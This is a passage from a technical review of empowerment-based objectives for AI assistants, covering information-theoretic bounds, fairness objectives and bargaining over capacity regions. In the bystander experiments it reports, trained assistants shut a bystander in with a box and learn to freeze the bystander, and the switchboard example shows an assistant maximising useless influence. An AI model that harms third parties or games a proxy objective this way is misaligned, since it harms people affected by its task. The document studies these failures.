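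The measure fails here because it covers only the influence an agent has while following its actual rule, whereas empowerment in the original sense is a capacity. Abel and colleagues allow for both versions, but they prove the mirror result and the bound for a fixed pair of rules, and the bound doesn't hold for capacities. Suppose Alice and Bob each copy the other's last action, and Alice starts with heads. They will show heads forever, and neither has any actual influence. Yet Alice could make Bob show any sequence she liked by departing from her rule, and Bob could do the same to her. Each has a capacity of about 1 bit per round, so their capacities add up to twice the bound on the influence they can exercise at the same time.

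## An assistant, its user and a bystander

In most of the cases so far, the channels were fixed and the agents could only choose how to use them. An assistant that moves boxes or opens doors changes the channels. The altruistic pendulum did something similar when it moved its neighbour to a position where the neighbour's torques had more effect. If a third agent shares the space, a change that gives one person more control may leave another with less.

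### Assistance by empowerment

Most designs for assistants infer a person's goal and then help to reach it, which goes badly if the inference is wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the assistant should instead raise the person's empowerment, so that the goal becomes easier to reach, whatever it is. In one test, blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that considered two goals, both wrong, freed the person to reach the real goal in only 55 per cent of trials, because it sometimes put a block on that goal. An assistant that raised empowerment succeeded every time, though the person took more steps. In a simulated moon landing with 20 human pilots, adding a rough substitute for empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the share of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. When that term had too much weight, the copilot hovered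 instead of landing.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced capacity with what they call effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's current action and a later state, I(action; later state | current state), computed for the way the person and the assistant actually behave. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over time. They prove that, for a long enough horizon, the square root of this sum is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so a high score guarantees a certain level of reward. The proof assumes that the person chooses noisily in favour of better outcomes, that the possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that every state is reachable. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, extended the approach to a coding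 assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. Of 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred it to a standard assistant.

Each of these assistants serves one person and takes no account of anyone else, though Myers and colleagues point out that a designer has to decide whom to empower.

### The bystander experiment

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a second person. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, consists of small grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, an assistant, the user it serves, and a bystander. The user and the bystander are simulated. Each gets a reward for reaching its own goal, and neither's reward depends on the other's. They can stand on the same goal square, so their rewards don't put them in conflict. But they can't walk through boxes or, outside goal squares,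 through each other.

The first version of the study used four hand-designed grids, each with a different kind of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | What happened to the bystander |
|---|---|
| Walk around and push or pull adjacent boxes | The assistant pushed a box into the hallway and left it there, shutting the bystander in |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | The bystander lost about as much control, although the user gained less |
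| Move any box from a distance | The bystander lost control although the assistant had no body to get in the way |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the goals and the keys that people had to collect first. In 106 of them, the user's empowerment rose during training and the bystander's fell. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't block the way with the box. These versions provide less independent evidence than 110 unrelated grids would, because the walls, boxes and starting positions were the same every time and the assistant's objective doesn't depend on the goals.

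A revised version with Zhang as a co-author, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, uses 400 randomly generated layouts instead. It compares four levels of ability and two training objectives. One assistant maximises the user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goal, while the other knows the user's goal and maximises the user's chance of reaching it. The paper measures harm by how much empowerment the bystander loses compared with when the assistant acts at random.

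Depending on the assistant, bystanders lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts. Chance can't explain a range this wide, since a rate based on only 100 layouts would have a margin of error of less than ten percentage points. Harm did not rise steadily with the assistant's ability. This may be because added abilities give an assistant more ways to avoid harm as well as to cause it. For example, an assistant that can push but not pull can't undo a bad push, and may be unable to free the user without blocking someone else.

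The program that generates the layouts puts the user in a cell with few free neighbours, places boxes around it, and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path to its goal. Because the user starts with few available moves and the bystander with a clear route, moving boxes is more likely to help the user and hurt the bystander. The rates therefore don't show how often an assistant would harm a bystander in an ordinary room. They also depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which moves boxes too and may have blocked or freed the bystander itself.

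There is little evidence yet from real people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, looked at how assistants might disempower their own users. It did not cover harm that one user does to another through an assistant, which it left to future work.

### The theorem on tradeoff actions

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call local tradeoff actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. They assume that later events can offset these immediate changes only to a limited extent. The reconstruction below uses its own notation and covers the simplest case, a choice between two actions.

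Let a be the tradeoff action and a′ the alternative. Compared with a′, action a gives the user g more bits of empowerment at once and costs the bystander l bits at once, with g and l both positive. Let J_U and J_B be the two people's discounted sums of empowerment from then on. Suppose that what happens later can take back at most k_U of the user's gain and restore at most k_B of the bystander's loss. Then

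J_U(a) − J_U(a′) ≥ g − k_U

J_B(a) − J_B(a′) ≤ −(l − k_B).

If k_U is smaller than g and k_B is smaller than l, the first difference is positive and the second is negative. An assistant that maximises J_U therefore chooses a, which leaves the bystander with less than a′ would.

This conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumptions that an action exists which helps one person and hurts the other, and that the future won't reverse either effect. The only further step is that an assistant maximising the user's total picks the action with the larger total. The experiment adds evidence about how common such actions are, which the argument doesn't show.

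The assumed limit on later effects is also strict. In the experiments, an episode has 50 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, so the 49 steps after the first have a combined weight of about 38.5. A difference of only 0.026 bits in each of those steps is enough to cancel an immediate gain of 1 bit. The assumption is more plausible for a box that nobody can move again than for one that the assistant could pull back a moment later.

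If the assistant has more than two actions, a third may help the user just as much without affecting the bystander. The inequalities still hold for a and a′, but they no longer imply that the assistant will choose a.

### Moving the region and moving within it

For any fixed arrangement of boxes, the user and the bystander form an interference channel, and their habits determine which point of its capacity region they reach. The assistant has no message to send and doesn't compete for a share of the rates. It determines which rates are possible by moving boxes, because each arrangement gives a different channel with its own capacity region.

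Radio engineers have studied a third party of this kind, called a reconfigurable surface. It is a panel of small elements that reflect radio waves with adjustable delays, so that the waves add up at a chosen place. It sends no messages of its own. *Intelligent Reflecting Surface Aided Multiple Access* (Zhang and Zhang, 2020) considers two users who transmit to one receiver with the help of such panels. Each setting of the panels gives the users a pentagon of achievable rates, as in the earlier multiple-access channels. The full capacity region is the convex hull of the union of these pentagons, because the panels can switch between settings on a schedule.

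They compared two ways to install the panels. If each user has a separate panel nearby, one setting is best for both users and is enough to give the whole region. The users still have to divide what the receiver can decode, but the choice of setting causes no conflict. If both users share one panel near the receiver, a setting that strengthens one user's signal may not suit the other's. Different points on the boundary then generally need different settings, so the third party has to decide whom to favour.

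A small example shows the same distinction for an assistant. Suppose the user can reach four places when free and the bystander can reach four when the hallway is open. They live far enough apart not to disturb each other, so each arrangement gives a rectangular region with the following sides, in bits:

| Arrangement | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stands in the user's way | 0 | 2 |
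| The assistant has pushed the box into the hallway | 2 | 1 |
| The assistant has stepped aside and left the box alone | 2 | 2 |

If only the first two arrangements were possible, the bystander would lose half a bit for every bit the user gained, even with the best schedule for switching between them. The third arrangement removes this tradeoff because its rectangle contains the other two. All three regions are rectangles, and any one of them alone would suggest that neither person limits the other, so the conflict appears only when one compares regions.

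A reflecting surface tuned for one radio user can help or harm bystanders. Yashvanth and Murthy (2023), in *Does an IRS Degrade Out-of-Band Performance?*, calculated that when one phone operator installs a surface for its own customers, another operator's customers also gain on average, because the surface gives their signals extra paths. With N elements in the surface, the reflected power grows in proportion to N for these bystanders and to N² for the customers it serves. Morin, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Assessment of the Spatial and Frequency Selectivity*, measured the effect in a test room. The surface hardly affected receivers with a direct view of the transmitter. For receivers behind a wall, tuning the surface for one of them changed the power at the others by between a gain of 15 decibels and a loss of 20, depending on the frequency.

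A loss of 20 decibels leaves a hundredth of the power. By the formula for the two rooms, a link whose signal was 100 times as strong as the noise would drop from 3.33 bits to 0.5. The calculation and the measurements are consistent, because an average gain can include a large loss for a particular receiver. Likewise, an assistant that is harmless to bystanders on average may still shut one of them in.

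### Forced and avoidable losses

A bystander's loss is avoidable if the assistant has another policy that gives the user at least as much control and the bystander more. Otherwise, any policy that gives the bystander more control gives the user less, and the loss is unavoidable because of what the user and bystander share.

Yang and colleagues describe the loss in their first grid as avoidable. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. Once the box was in the hallway, the assistant had no reason to pull it back, because its objective didn't include the bystander's situation. An assistant could avoid a loss like this by choosing, among policies that are equally good for the user, the one that is best for the bystander.

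Other losses probably come with any successful help. In the corridor example, suppose the user and the bystander stand with one tile between them, and each steps left, stays or steps right with equal probability. If each senses only their own position, each has 1.35 bits of influence on it. A person with no neighbour has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because no one else can take the tile they try to step onto. Freeing a trapped user can therefore reduce the bystander's influence by 0.23 bits by putting another person in the corridor, even if the assistant never touches a box near the bystander.

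The same numbers may explain why the assistant learned to use the freeze. If it freezes the bystander, the user's influence on their own position rises from 1.35 to 1.58 bits, while the bystander's drops to zero until the freeze ends. The assistant's score counts the user's gain of 0.23 bits but not the bystander's loss of 1.35. A tie-breaking rule wouldn't help here, because freezing raises the score. If the two people are touching, though, freezing lowers the user's influence from 1.05 to 0.92 bits, because a frozen bystander can't move out of the way.

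The rates from the 400 layouts don't separate these kinds of loss, because they measure what the trained assistants did, not what the best alternative would have done. An assistant trained on the sum of both people's empowerment mostly spared the bystander in the earlier layouts, but it also reduced the user's reward, so that result doesn't separate them either. A direct test would search each layout for the policy that does most for the bystander without reducing what the user gets. Any loss that remained under that policy would be forced. The experiment does establish that training an assistant for one person often produces avoidable harm in layouts of this kind, since its first grid contains a clear example, but it doesn't show what share of the 27 to 96 per cent is avoidable.

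### Effective empowerment and capacity

Effective empowerment measures how much influence people exercise with their present habits, while capacity measures the most they could exercise. Suppose the bystander has four exits and uses only two of them, equally often. Its effective empowerment is 1 bit and its capacity is 2 bits. If the assistant blocks the two unused exits, the capacity falls to 1 bit but the effective empowerment doesn't change, so an assistant judged by effective empowerment could remove every option a person isn't using without penalty. If the bystander instead starts using all four exits equally often, its effective empowerment doubles while its capacity stays the same.

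The difference is greatest for people who know what they want. In the revised experiment, the simulated people use a planning algorithm to find the shortest path to their goals. If the goal is fixed and the planner always makes the same choice in the same situation, the person's effective empowerment is zero, like the thermostat's, no matter how many routes are open.

The experiment avoids this result because its estimates don't use the people's actual policies. Yang and colleagues define their measure as effective empowerment, but the assistant doesn't know the user's policy, so they assume random behaviour instead. Their estimator works as follows:

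1. Fix the person's first action and let everyone else choose at random.
2. Let everyone, including that person, act at random for the remaining steps.
3. Record where the person ends up, and repeat many times for each possible first action.
4. Compute the mutual information between the first action and the final position, with all first actions equally likely.

The estimate with random actions is a lower bound on capacity, provided the others behave the same way in both calculations. The first version of the study calls it a lower bound on effective empowerment, but that isn't true in general, because a person who always does the same thing has zero effective empowerment and can still get a positive estimate.

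The bound can be far below the capacity. *Achieving near-Capacity on Large Discrete Memoryless Channels with Uniform Distributed Selected Input* (2010) reports that making inputs equally likely loses little capacity when a channel has only two inputs, but that the choice of input distribution matters more when there are many. Counting only the first action loses much more over several steps. On the open grid, the first of two random moves gives 1.22 bits about the final position, while two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits.

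Measuring capacity gives a different loss from an estimate that assumes equally likely actions. If an assistant encloses a bystander on three sides, as in the dead end of the maze, the bystander's one-step capacity falls from 2.32 bits to 1, a loss of 1.32. The estimate falls from 2.32 bits to 0.72, a loss of 1.60. The choice of measure also affects what the assistant learns. If it learns from an estimate that assumes the bystander moves randomly, it is rewarded for freezing someone who may be walking predictably out of the user's way.

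But unlike the separately computed capacities on the staircase, the estimator's two scores assume the same random behaviour by both people. For a given state and a given way for the assistant to act, the pair of scores is therefore a point inside the region. Because the assumed behaviour never changes, any difference in scores between two states comes entirely from the channels. The experiment therefore measures how the assistant moves the region, by following one reference point in it. It doesn't measure what the two people could gain or lose by using a given arrangement differently.

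## Objectives that combine several agents' empowerment

The assistant in the previous section shut the bystander in because its objective counted only the user's control. Each agent in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* likewise raised a single agent's empowerment, either its own or another's. Other researchers have tried objectives that combine the empowerment of several agents. Such an objective has to specify how much of one agent's control is worth giving up for another's, which a capacity region doesn't determine.

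### A companion for video games

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted a computer-controlled companion that could support a player in any game without rules written for that game. On each turn, their companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

0.5·E(player) + 0.3·E(transfer) + 0.2·E(companion).

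E(player) and E(companion) are the two agents' empowerments, calculated two actions ahead. E(transfer) is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to the player's sensor, so it is high where the companion could strongly affect what the player perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues found the weights by experiment.

They tested the companion in a simple dungeon game and described what it did in four scenes. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy if the player's empowerment had any positive weight, because a dead player has no empowerment. In another scene, the player left the room through a narrow corridor. The companion has few options in a corridor, so it would have stayed in the room if it had maximized only its own empowerment, but it followed the player when the transfer term had a weight of at least 0.3. When enemies threatened both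 of them, the companion saved itself first if the player would only be hurt, and sacrificed itself if the player would otherwise die.

The formula needed two repairs. The companion looked only two actions ahead, so it ignored shots that would not kill the player within that time. To fix this, the designers made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell. The companion also sometimes fled from the player, who could in theory have shot it, so they excluded player actions likely to kill the companion from its forecasts. The companion's behavior therefore depends on what it expects others to do as well as on the weights. The evidence is only qualitative, and Guckelsberger and colleagues left the question of how enjoyable the companion is to play with for later work.

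*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) turns the companion into an opponent by making it minimise the player's empowerment. The opponent still maximises transfer empowerment, because it must stay where it can affect the player. Transfer empowerment therefore measures how much one agent can affect another, whether to help or to harm it.

### Social empowerment

Agents that train together can come to rely on one another's habits and fail when a partner changes its behaviour. To prevent this, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, added one of two bonuses to the reward for the task:

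- Transfer empowerment is max I(A's action; B's next action | state), the most influence A could have on what B does next.
- Joint empowerment is max I(all agents' actions; next state | state), the most information the agents could put into the world together.

This transfer term ends at B's action instead of B's sensor, so it is high only if B responds to A. Because the term is a capacity, A can earn the bonus without varying its behaviour. An earlier method by Jaques and colleagues rewarded the actual mutual information between actions, which can conflict with settling on one good strategy. Joint empowerment treats the group as a single organism, so it corresponds to the coordinated capacity of Capdepuy and colleagues.

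The following table compares the bonuses with MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together:

| Task | Measure | MADDPG | With transfer empowerment | With joint empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker guides a listener to one of 3 landmarks | Target reached | 92.0% | 91.1% | Not tested |
| The same with 6 landmarks, 5 symbols and obstacles | Target reached | 40.5% | 61.1% | Not tested |
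| Three agents each go to a different landmark | Success | 80.5% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| Three cars meet at junctions | Collisions | 12.7% | Not tested | 5.6% |

The bonuses helped most on the harder tasks, although the tables don't show how much results varied between training runs. In 2022, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues continued with transfer empowerment in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*.

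In the first three tasks, all the agents share one reward, so none can gain at another's expense, and the results provide little evidence about how to divide control. Joint empowerment can't settle that either, because it can be the same for very different divisions. The pair has 4 bits if A can choose among 16 outcomes while B is locked in, and also if each can choose among four outcomes of its own.

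### Adding the bystander to the objective

Yang and colleagues tried the simplest way to protect a bystander, which is to maximise J_U + J_B, the sum of the user's and the bystander's discounted empowerment. They credit van der Heiden and colleagues with this objective, but neither of the bonuses above is a sum of individual empowerments.

They tested the sum on the 110 versions of their first grid. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant raised it in 52 per cent of those cases and had no significant effect in the rest. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, it significantly raised the bystander's reward and significantly lowered the user's across all 106. In one layout they show in detail, the user lost empowerment as well as reward, but both people still did better than with an assistant that acted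 at random.

The split between 52 and 48 per cent is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues give a single p-value for each group, which suggests that they sorted the layouts by outcome and then tested each group. If so, a significant rise in the first group is almost guaranteed, and a p-value of 0.10 in the second doesn't show that the bystander was unaffected there.

A single setting of the weights can't establish the fundamental tradeoff that Yang and colleagues see between sparing the bystander and rewarding the user. With equal weights, a loss of empowerment to the user increases the sum whenever the bystander gains more, even if a smaller loss, or none, would have prevented the harm.

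The sum rules out trades in which one agent loses much more than the other gains. In the corridor example, when the assistant froze the bystander, the user gained 0.23 bits and the bystander lost 1.35. An assistant would do this only if it weighted the user's bits almost six times as heavily as the bystander's. Yang and colleagues leave open which weights are right, since there is no ground truth about whom to favour. They also point out that with many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what actions each can take.

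### What different objectives select

A capacity region shows how sensitive the best point for a weighted sum of the agents' empowerment is to the sum's coefficients. On the adder channel, where A and B can each place a weight on a scale, the efficient points lie on the edge between (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Every point there has a total of 1.5 bits, so a sum with equal coefficients gives them all the same score. If A's coefficient is 0.51 and B's is 0.49, the best point is (1, 0.5), which scores 0.755 compared with 0.75 for the equal split (0.75, 0.75). Swapping the coefficients changes each by only 0.02, but it moves the best point to (0.5, 1) and so shifts half a bit from A to B.

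*Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (Madiman, 2008) explains why this also happens in multiple-access channels other than the adder. With the input distributions fixed, the efficient points of a multiple-access channel form a flat face with one corner for each order in which a receiver could decode the senders. A weighted sum always has a maximum at one of these corners, however many senders there are.

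Maximising the smaller of the two rates, or their product, instead selects the middle point, (0.75, 0.75) on the adder. Reaching it requires a receiver that knows both codebooks. The receiver must also decode both messages together, or the agents must time-share between the corners. If the receiver lacks the codebooks, each agent gets 0.52 bits when both act at once.

Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, in *Operating Point Selection in Multiple Access Rate Regions*, study a family of objectives that includes all three. Each value of α gives one objective, which is to maximise the sum of x^(1−α)/(1−α) over the agents' rates x. Setting α = 0 gives the plain sum, α close to 1 gives the same choice as the product, and a very large α favours the agent with the smaller rate. On a region like the pentagon, every positive α selects the same point, which is the equal split if that lies on the efficient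 edge and otherwise the corner nearest to it.

With a positive α, the split between agents also changes more smoothly as their weights change. As long as the best point lies on the edge, each agent's share of the total is proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/α. On the adder, if A's weight is twice B's, the weighted product gives A 1 bit and B 0.5. With α = 2, A gets 0.88 bits and B gets 0.62, and as α increases further, both approach 0.75. A designer who is unsure of the weights may therefore prefer one of these objectives to a sum.

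The objectives' solutions differ more if the region has a curved boundary. Suppose A and B take turns to change a shared thermometer reading and save power between turns. A has an average power of 12, B has 3, and the noise is 1. The total is largest, at 2 bits, when each agent acts for a share of the time proportional to its power. A then gets 1.6 bits and B gets 0.4. If they divide the time so that their rates are equal, each gets 0.83 bits and the total falls to 1.66. Maximising the sum therefore favours the stronger agent here, even though both agents have the same weight.

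### When the agents cannot take turns

Without time-sharing, the set of reachable points may not be convex, and maximizing a weighted sum of the agents' empowerment may then miss some efficient points. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and the maximum is where that line first touches the set as it moves in from outside. If the boundary has a dent, the line never touches the points inside it, whatever its slope.

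The staircase lamp has such a dent if A and B act at once and nobody decodes their actions. Their influences can be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.21, 0.21), among others. Even with equal weights, (0.21, 0.21) scores less than half as much as either extreme, so maximising any weighted sum gives one agent all the influence. Maximising the smaller influence or the product of the two selects (0.21, 0.21). This point is efficient as long as the agents have no schedule for taking turns.

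Altman and colleagues describe a similar case in which two radios share a channel without a common clock and packets that overlap are lost. The boundary of the capacity region is √x + √y = 1, where x and y are the radios' rates. An equal split gives each radio a rate of ¼, while one radio alone would get a rate of 1. When α is below ½, their family of objectives is maximized by letting only one radio transmit. At exactly ½, every point on the boundary scores the same, and above ½ the equal split scores highest.

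Such regions may not even have a max-min fair point. Altman and colleagues call a point max-min fair if raising any agent's rate would require lowering the rate of another agent whose rate is no higher. Suppose the only efficient points are (0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3). Moving from either point to the other raises the lower rate and reduces only the higher one, so neither point is max-min fair.

### Protecting a person's last option

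A sum allows an assistant to take away one person's last choice if others gain enough. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive an objective that limits this. If person h has I_h bits of power, the group's power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h), summed over all people,

where ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective protects those with little power. They derive this form from axioms. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P, and adding a person with unlimited power must leave it unchanged.

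Suppose everyone has 1 bit and an assistant takes one person's bit away. That person's term rises from 2^(−ξ) to 1. If k other people gain unlimited power, each of their terms falls from 2^(−ξ) to 0. These gains can't make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, which *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) discusses, no gain to one other person can make up for the loss. For the same to hold with gains to ten others, ξ must be about 3.5.

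The formula also selects (0.75, 0.75) on the adder if the agents' rates are used as I_h. On the staircase without turns, however, setting ξ = 1 gives one agent everything. Compared with the equal split, B loses only 0.21 bits while A gains 0.79, and the guarantee protects only people who start with a full bit. By this calculation, the equal split scores higher only when ξ exceeds about 4.3. How much inequality aversion an assistant needs therefore depends on both the shape of the region and the designer's values.

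### Whether one agent's bit equals another's

All these objectives compare agents' empowerment in bits, but the number of bits depends on an agent's body and sensors. On the open grid, a sensor that also reported the position after the first step raised two-step empowerment from 3.70 to 4.64 bits. If two agents differed only in their sensors, an assistant that maximised the smaller value would start by helping the one with the simpler sensor, although both can reach the same positions.

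Speed has a similar effect. Suppose a person can set a lamp once a second and a robot can set its own lamp ten times a second. If each can sense every change it makes, the person has 1 bit per second and the robot has 10. Maximizing an equal-weight sum would favor taking away the person's lamp over slowing the robot by a fifth, because the first reduces the sum by 1 bit per second and the second by 2.

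The objectives are sensitive to different measurement errors. Adding a fixed number of bits to one agent's score in every situation doesn't change which situation has the largest sum, but it can change which has the largest product or the largest minimum score. Doubling one agent's score in every situation doesn't change which has the largest product, but it can change which has the largest sum or minimum. Choosing the weights in a sum therefore still requires a judgement about what the bits are worth.

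Heitzig and Potham avoid some of these problems by defining power through goals instead of sensors. For each goal a person might have, they calculate the probability of reaching it, discounted for delay. They raise each of these probabilities to an exponent ζ greater than 1, add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment in a deterministic world, but unreliable options count for less.

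This measure can also account for human mistakes. An assistant that maximises channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, but a person faced with too many may choose badly. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19.

But the result now depends on the list of possible goals. If the list distinguishes ten ways for one person to spend an evening and only two for another, the first person starts with more bits. Heitzig and Potham count the choice of goals as a possible source of error. They also leave for later work the question a capacity region is supposed to answer, which is how people affect one another's power.

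### Bargaining over the region

Another approach lets the agents negotiate how to divide the region. How much each can demand depends on its baseline, which is what it would get without an agreement.

La and Anantharam (2004), in *A Game-theoretic Look at the Gaussian Multiaccess Channel*, studied senders that can form coalitions and threaten to jam the channel unless they get higher rates. The value of a coalition is the total rate it can guarantee its members whatever the other senders do. An allocation of rates is in the core if no coalition could guarantee its members a higher total by leaving. La and Anantharam proved that exactly one allocation satisfies a set of fairness axioms, and that this allocation is always achievable and lies in the core.

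*Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) points out that the core contains many divisions, which is why La and Anantharam needed another criterion, "envy-free" fairness, to choose among them. In the shared thermometer example, suppose the two agents, with powers of 12 and 3, now act at once. If B uses all its power as noise, A can still get 1 bit. If A does the same, B can get only 0.15 bits. Together they can get 2 bits, so the core contains every division that gives A between 1 and 1.85 bits and B the rest, which is the whole sloping edge of the pentagon.

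Which of these divisions looks fair depends on the baseline. If the agents start from zero and maximise the product of their rates, each gets 1 bit. If they start from what each can secure against jamming and split the remaining 0.85 bits equally, A gets 1.43 bits and B gets 0.57, so counting the threat of jamming moves 0.43 bits from the weaker agent to the stronger one. The Shapley value, a standard rule in cooperative game theory that Madiman describes as the average of the corners, also gives this second division.

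*The Gaussian Multiple Access Wiretap Channel with Selfish Transmitters* (2024) adds an eavesdropper from whom the senders want to keep their messages secret. If the eavesdropper's signal is a degraded version of the receiver's, no coalition of senders has a reason to leave the full group. Otherwise, cooperation may not benefit every sender, and the core can be empty.

The capacity region doesn't determine the baseline. On the adder, each agent can hold the other to half a bit by placing its weight at random, so each has a baseline of 0.5. The agents have 1.5 bits together, and splitting the remaining half bit equally gives each of them 0.75. Now suppose B can also jam the scale so that it reads 1 whatever A does. This action doesn't add any rate pairs to the region, but it lets B reduce A's rate to zero. The baselines are then 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and splitting the remaining bit equally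 gives A 0.5 and B 1, so A gets a quarter of a bit less than before.

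## Influence that serves no goal: the switchboard example

A person can have many bits of influence over things that nobody cares about, so an objective that adds up or compares people's bits of control can count influence that isn't worth having. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a robot that maximises a person's empowerment leaves that person unable to reach any goal.

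In the switchboard example, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to reach one of them. The hub also has a board with seven switches that do nothing except change position. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip one switch or wait. A robot can either connect the switches and lock the doors, or unlock the doors and freeze the switches.

If the robot connects the switches, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each step, which gives eight distinguishable options. Trying a locked door has the same result as waiting, so it doesn't add an option. Over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, none of which includes entering a room. Because the world is deterministic, the person's empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits.

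If the robot unlocks the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at step 1, 2 or 3, and then stays there. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 histories, plus one in which the person waits throughout. The empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits, and the person can reach any of the four goals with certainty. Choosing a room accounts for only 2 of these bits, and the rest come from choosing when to enter.

The useless board therefore gives 5.3 bits more than the open doors. Even two switches would be enough for the board to exceed the doors, since they allow 3³ = 27 histories. With seven switches and ten steps, the board would give 30 bits and the open doors 5.36.

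These figures are based on whole histories. The original definition of empowerment uses only final readings, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In three steps the person can change up to three switches, which allows 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 final settings, or 6 bits. With the doors open, the person ends in one of four rooms or in the hub, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

### From reaching goals to bits

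The ability to reach many different goals does guarantee some empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a chain of inequalities:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the history that follows, so it measures how much an observer could learn about the goal from that history. Directed information here measures how much the person's actual actions influence later states. The floor applies when the person has one of N equally likely goals and no history satisfies two of them.

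Empowerment is at the top because it is a maximum over all possible behaviour, including the person's actual behaviour. Goal revelation can't exceed the directed information because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

The floor comes from Fano's inequality, which turns a probability of error into a limit on uncertainty. Suppose an observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they reached. If this guess is wrong with probability e, the observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal is at most

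h(e) + e·log₂(N − 1).

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second is the uncertainty, if the guess is wrong, about which of the other N − 1 goals the person had. Subtracting this limit from the initial uncertainty, log₂ N, gives the floor.

For example, a person who would succeed nine times in ten at whichever of four goals they pursued must have at least 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits of empowerment. Conversely, 1 bit of empowerment limits the average chance of success across four such goals to about 81 per cent. The average may be much lower, such as 50 per cent if the bit comes from two open doors while the other two are locked.

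Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on goal revelation that must hold even when failure at one goal looks like success at another. With two goals and a 90 per cent chance of success at each, the bound is 0.53 bits, which is also the capacity of the lamp that reversed one command in ten. If every failure instead has the same result, and that result can't be mistaken for success at either goal, goal revelation is 0.9 bits, as with the lamp that had an error light.

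### The scrambled interface

The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. In the switchboard example, a person who wants to enter a room keeps trying a locked door. The history is the same whichever room they want, so their goal revelation is zero even though they have 9 bits of empowerment. They could use the switches to signal their goal, but that would reveal at most 2 bits and wouldn't open a door.

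High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose an interface has two commands, each of which achieves its goal nine times in ten and otherwise produces the same failure. Someone then swaps the wiring, so each command does what the other used to. If the person keeps using the old commands, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about the goal, but the person never achieves it. The floor drops from 0.53 bits to zero. Empowerment stays the same because the person can still produce the same results by switching commands.

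A person who noticed the swap could change commands and succeed nine times in ten again. The swap therefore does lasting harm only if the person can't learn the new wiring, perhaps because it keeps changing or because they have only one chance to use it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that Reddy, Levine and Dragan noticed a similar problem with shuffled key bindings in 2022. The 2022 remedy relied on users giving less consistent commands through an unintuitive interface.

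A second floor works with records of real interactions, even if some histories satisfy several goals. It compares how often people achieve the goal they pursue with how often a goal picked at random would be satisfied. Suppose there are ten possible goals, people achieve the one they want 80 per cent of the time, and an average interaction satisfies two of the ten. A random goal then has a 20 per cent chance, and goal revelation must be at least

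0.8·log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits.

But the formula would give 0.32 bits if people never achieved the goal they pursued and an average interaction satisfied two other goals. Anyone who uses it to monitor a deployed system therefore has to check the success rate as well as the number of bits.

### Random environments

The switchboard and the scrambled interface are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the simulated person always took the action most likely to achieve the goal.

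Across the 50,000 states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits. Goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits, or 85 per cent of that, and the floor averaged 0.274. An observer started with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, so most of it remained. Noise accounted for 1.69 bits of the remainder, and pairs of goals with the same best action accounted for the other 0.14.

The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments. A random choice among 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the result to a coin flip. On average, the state with the most goal revelation ranked at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment.

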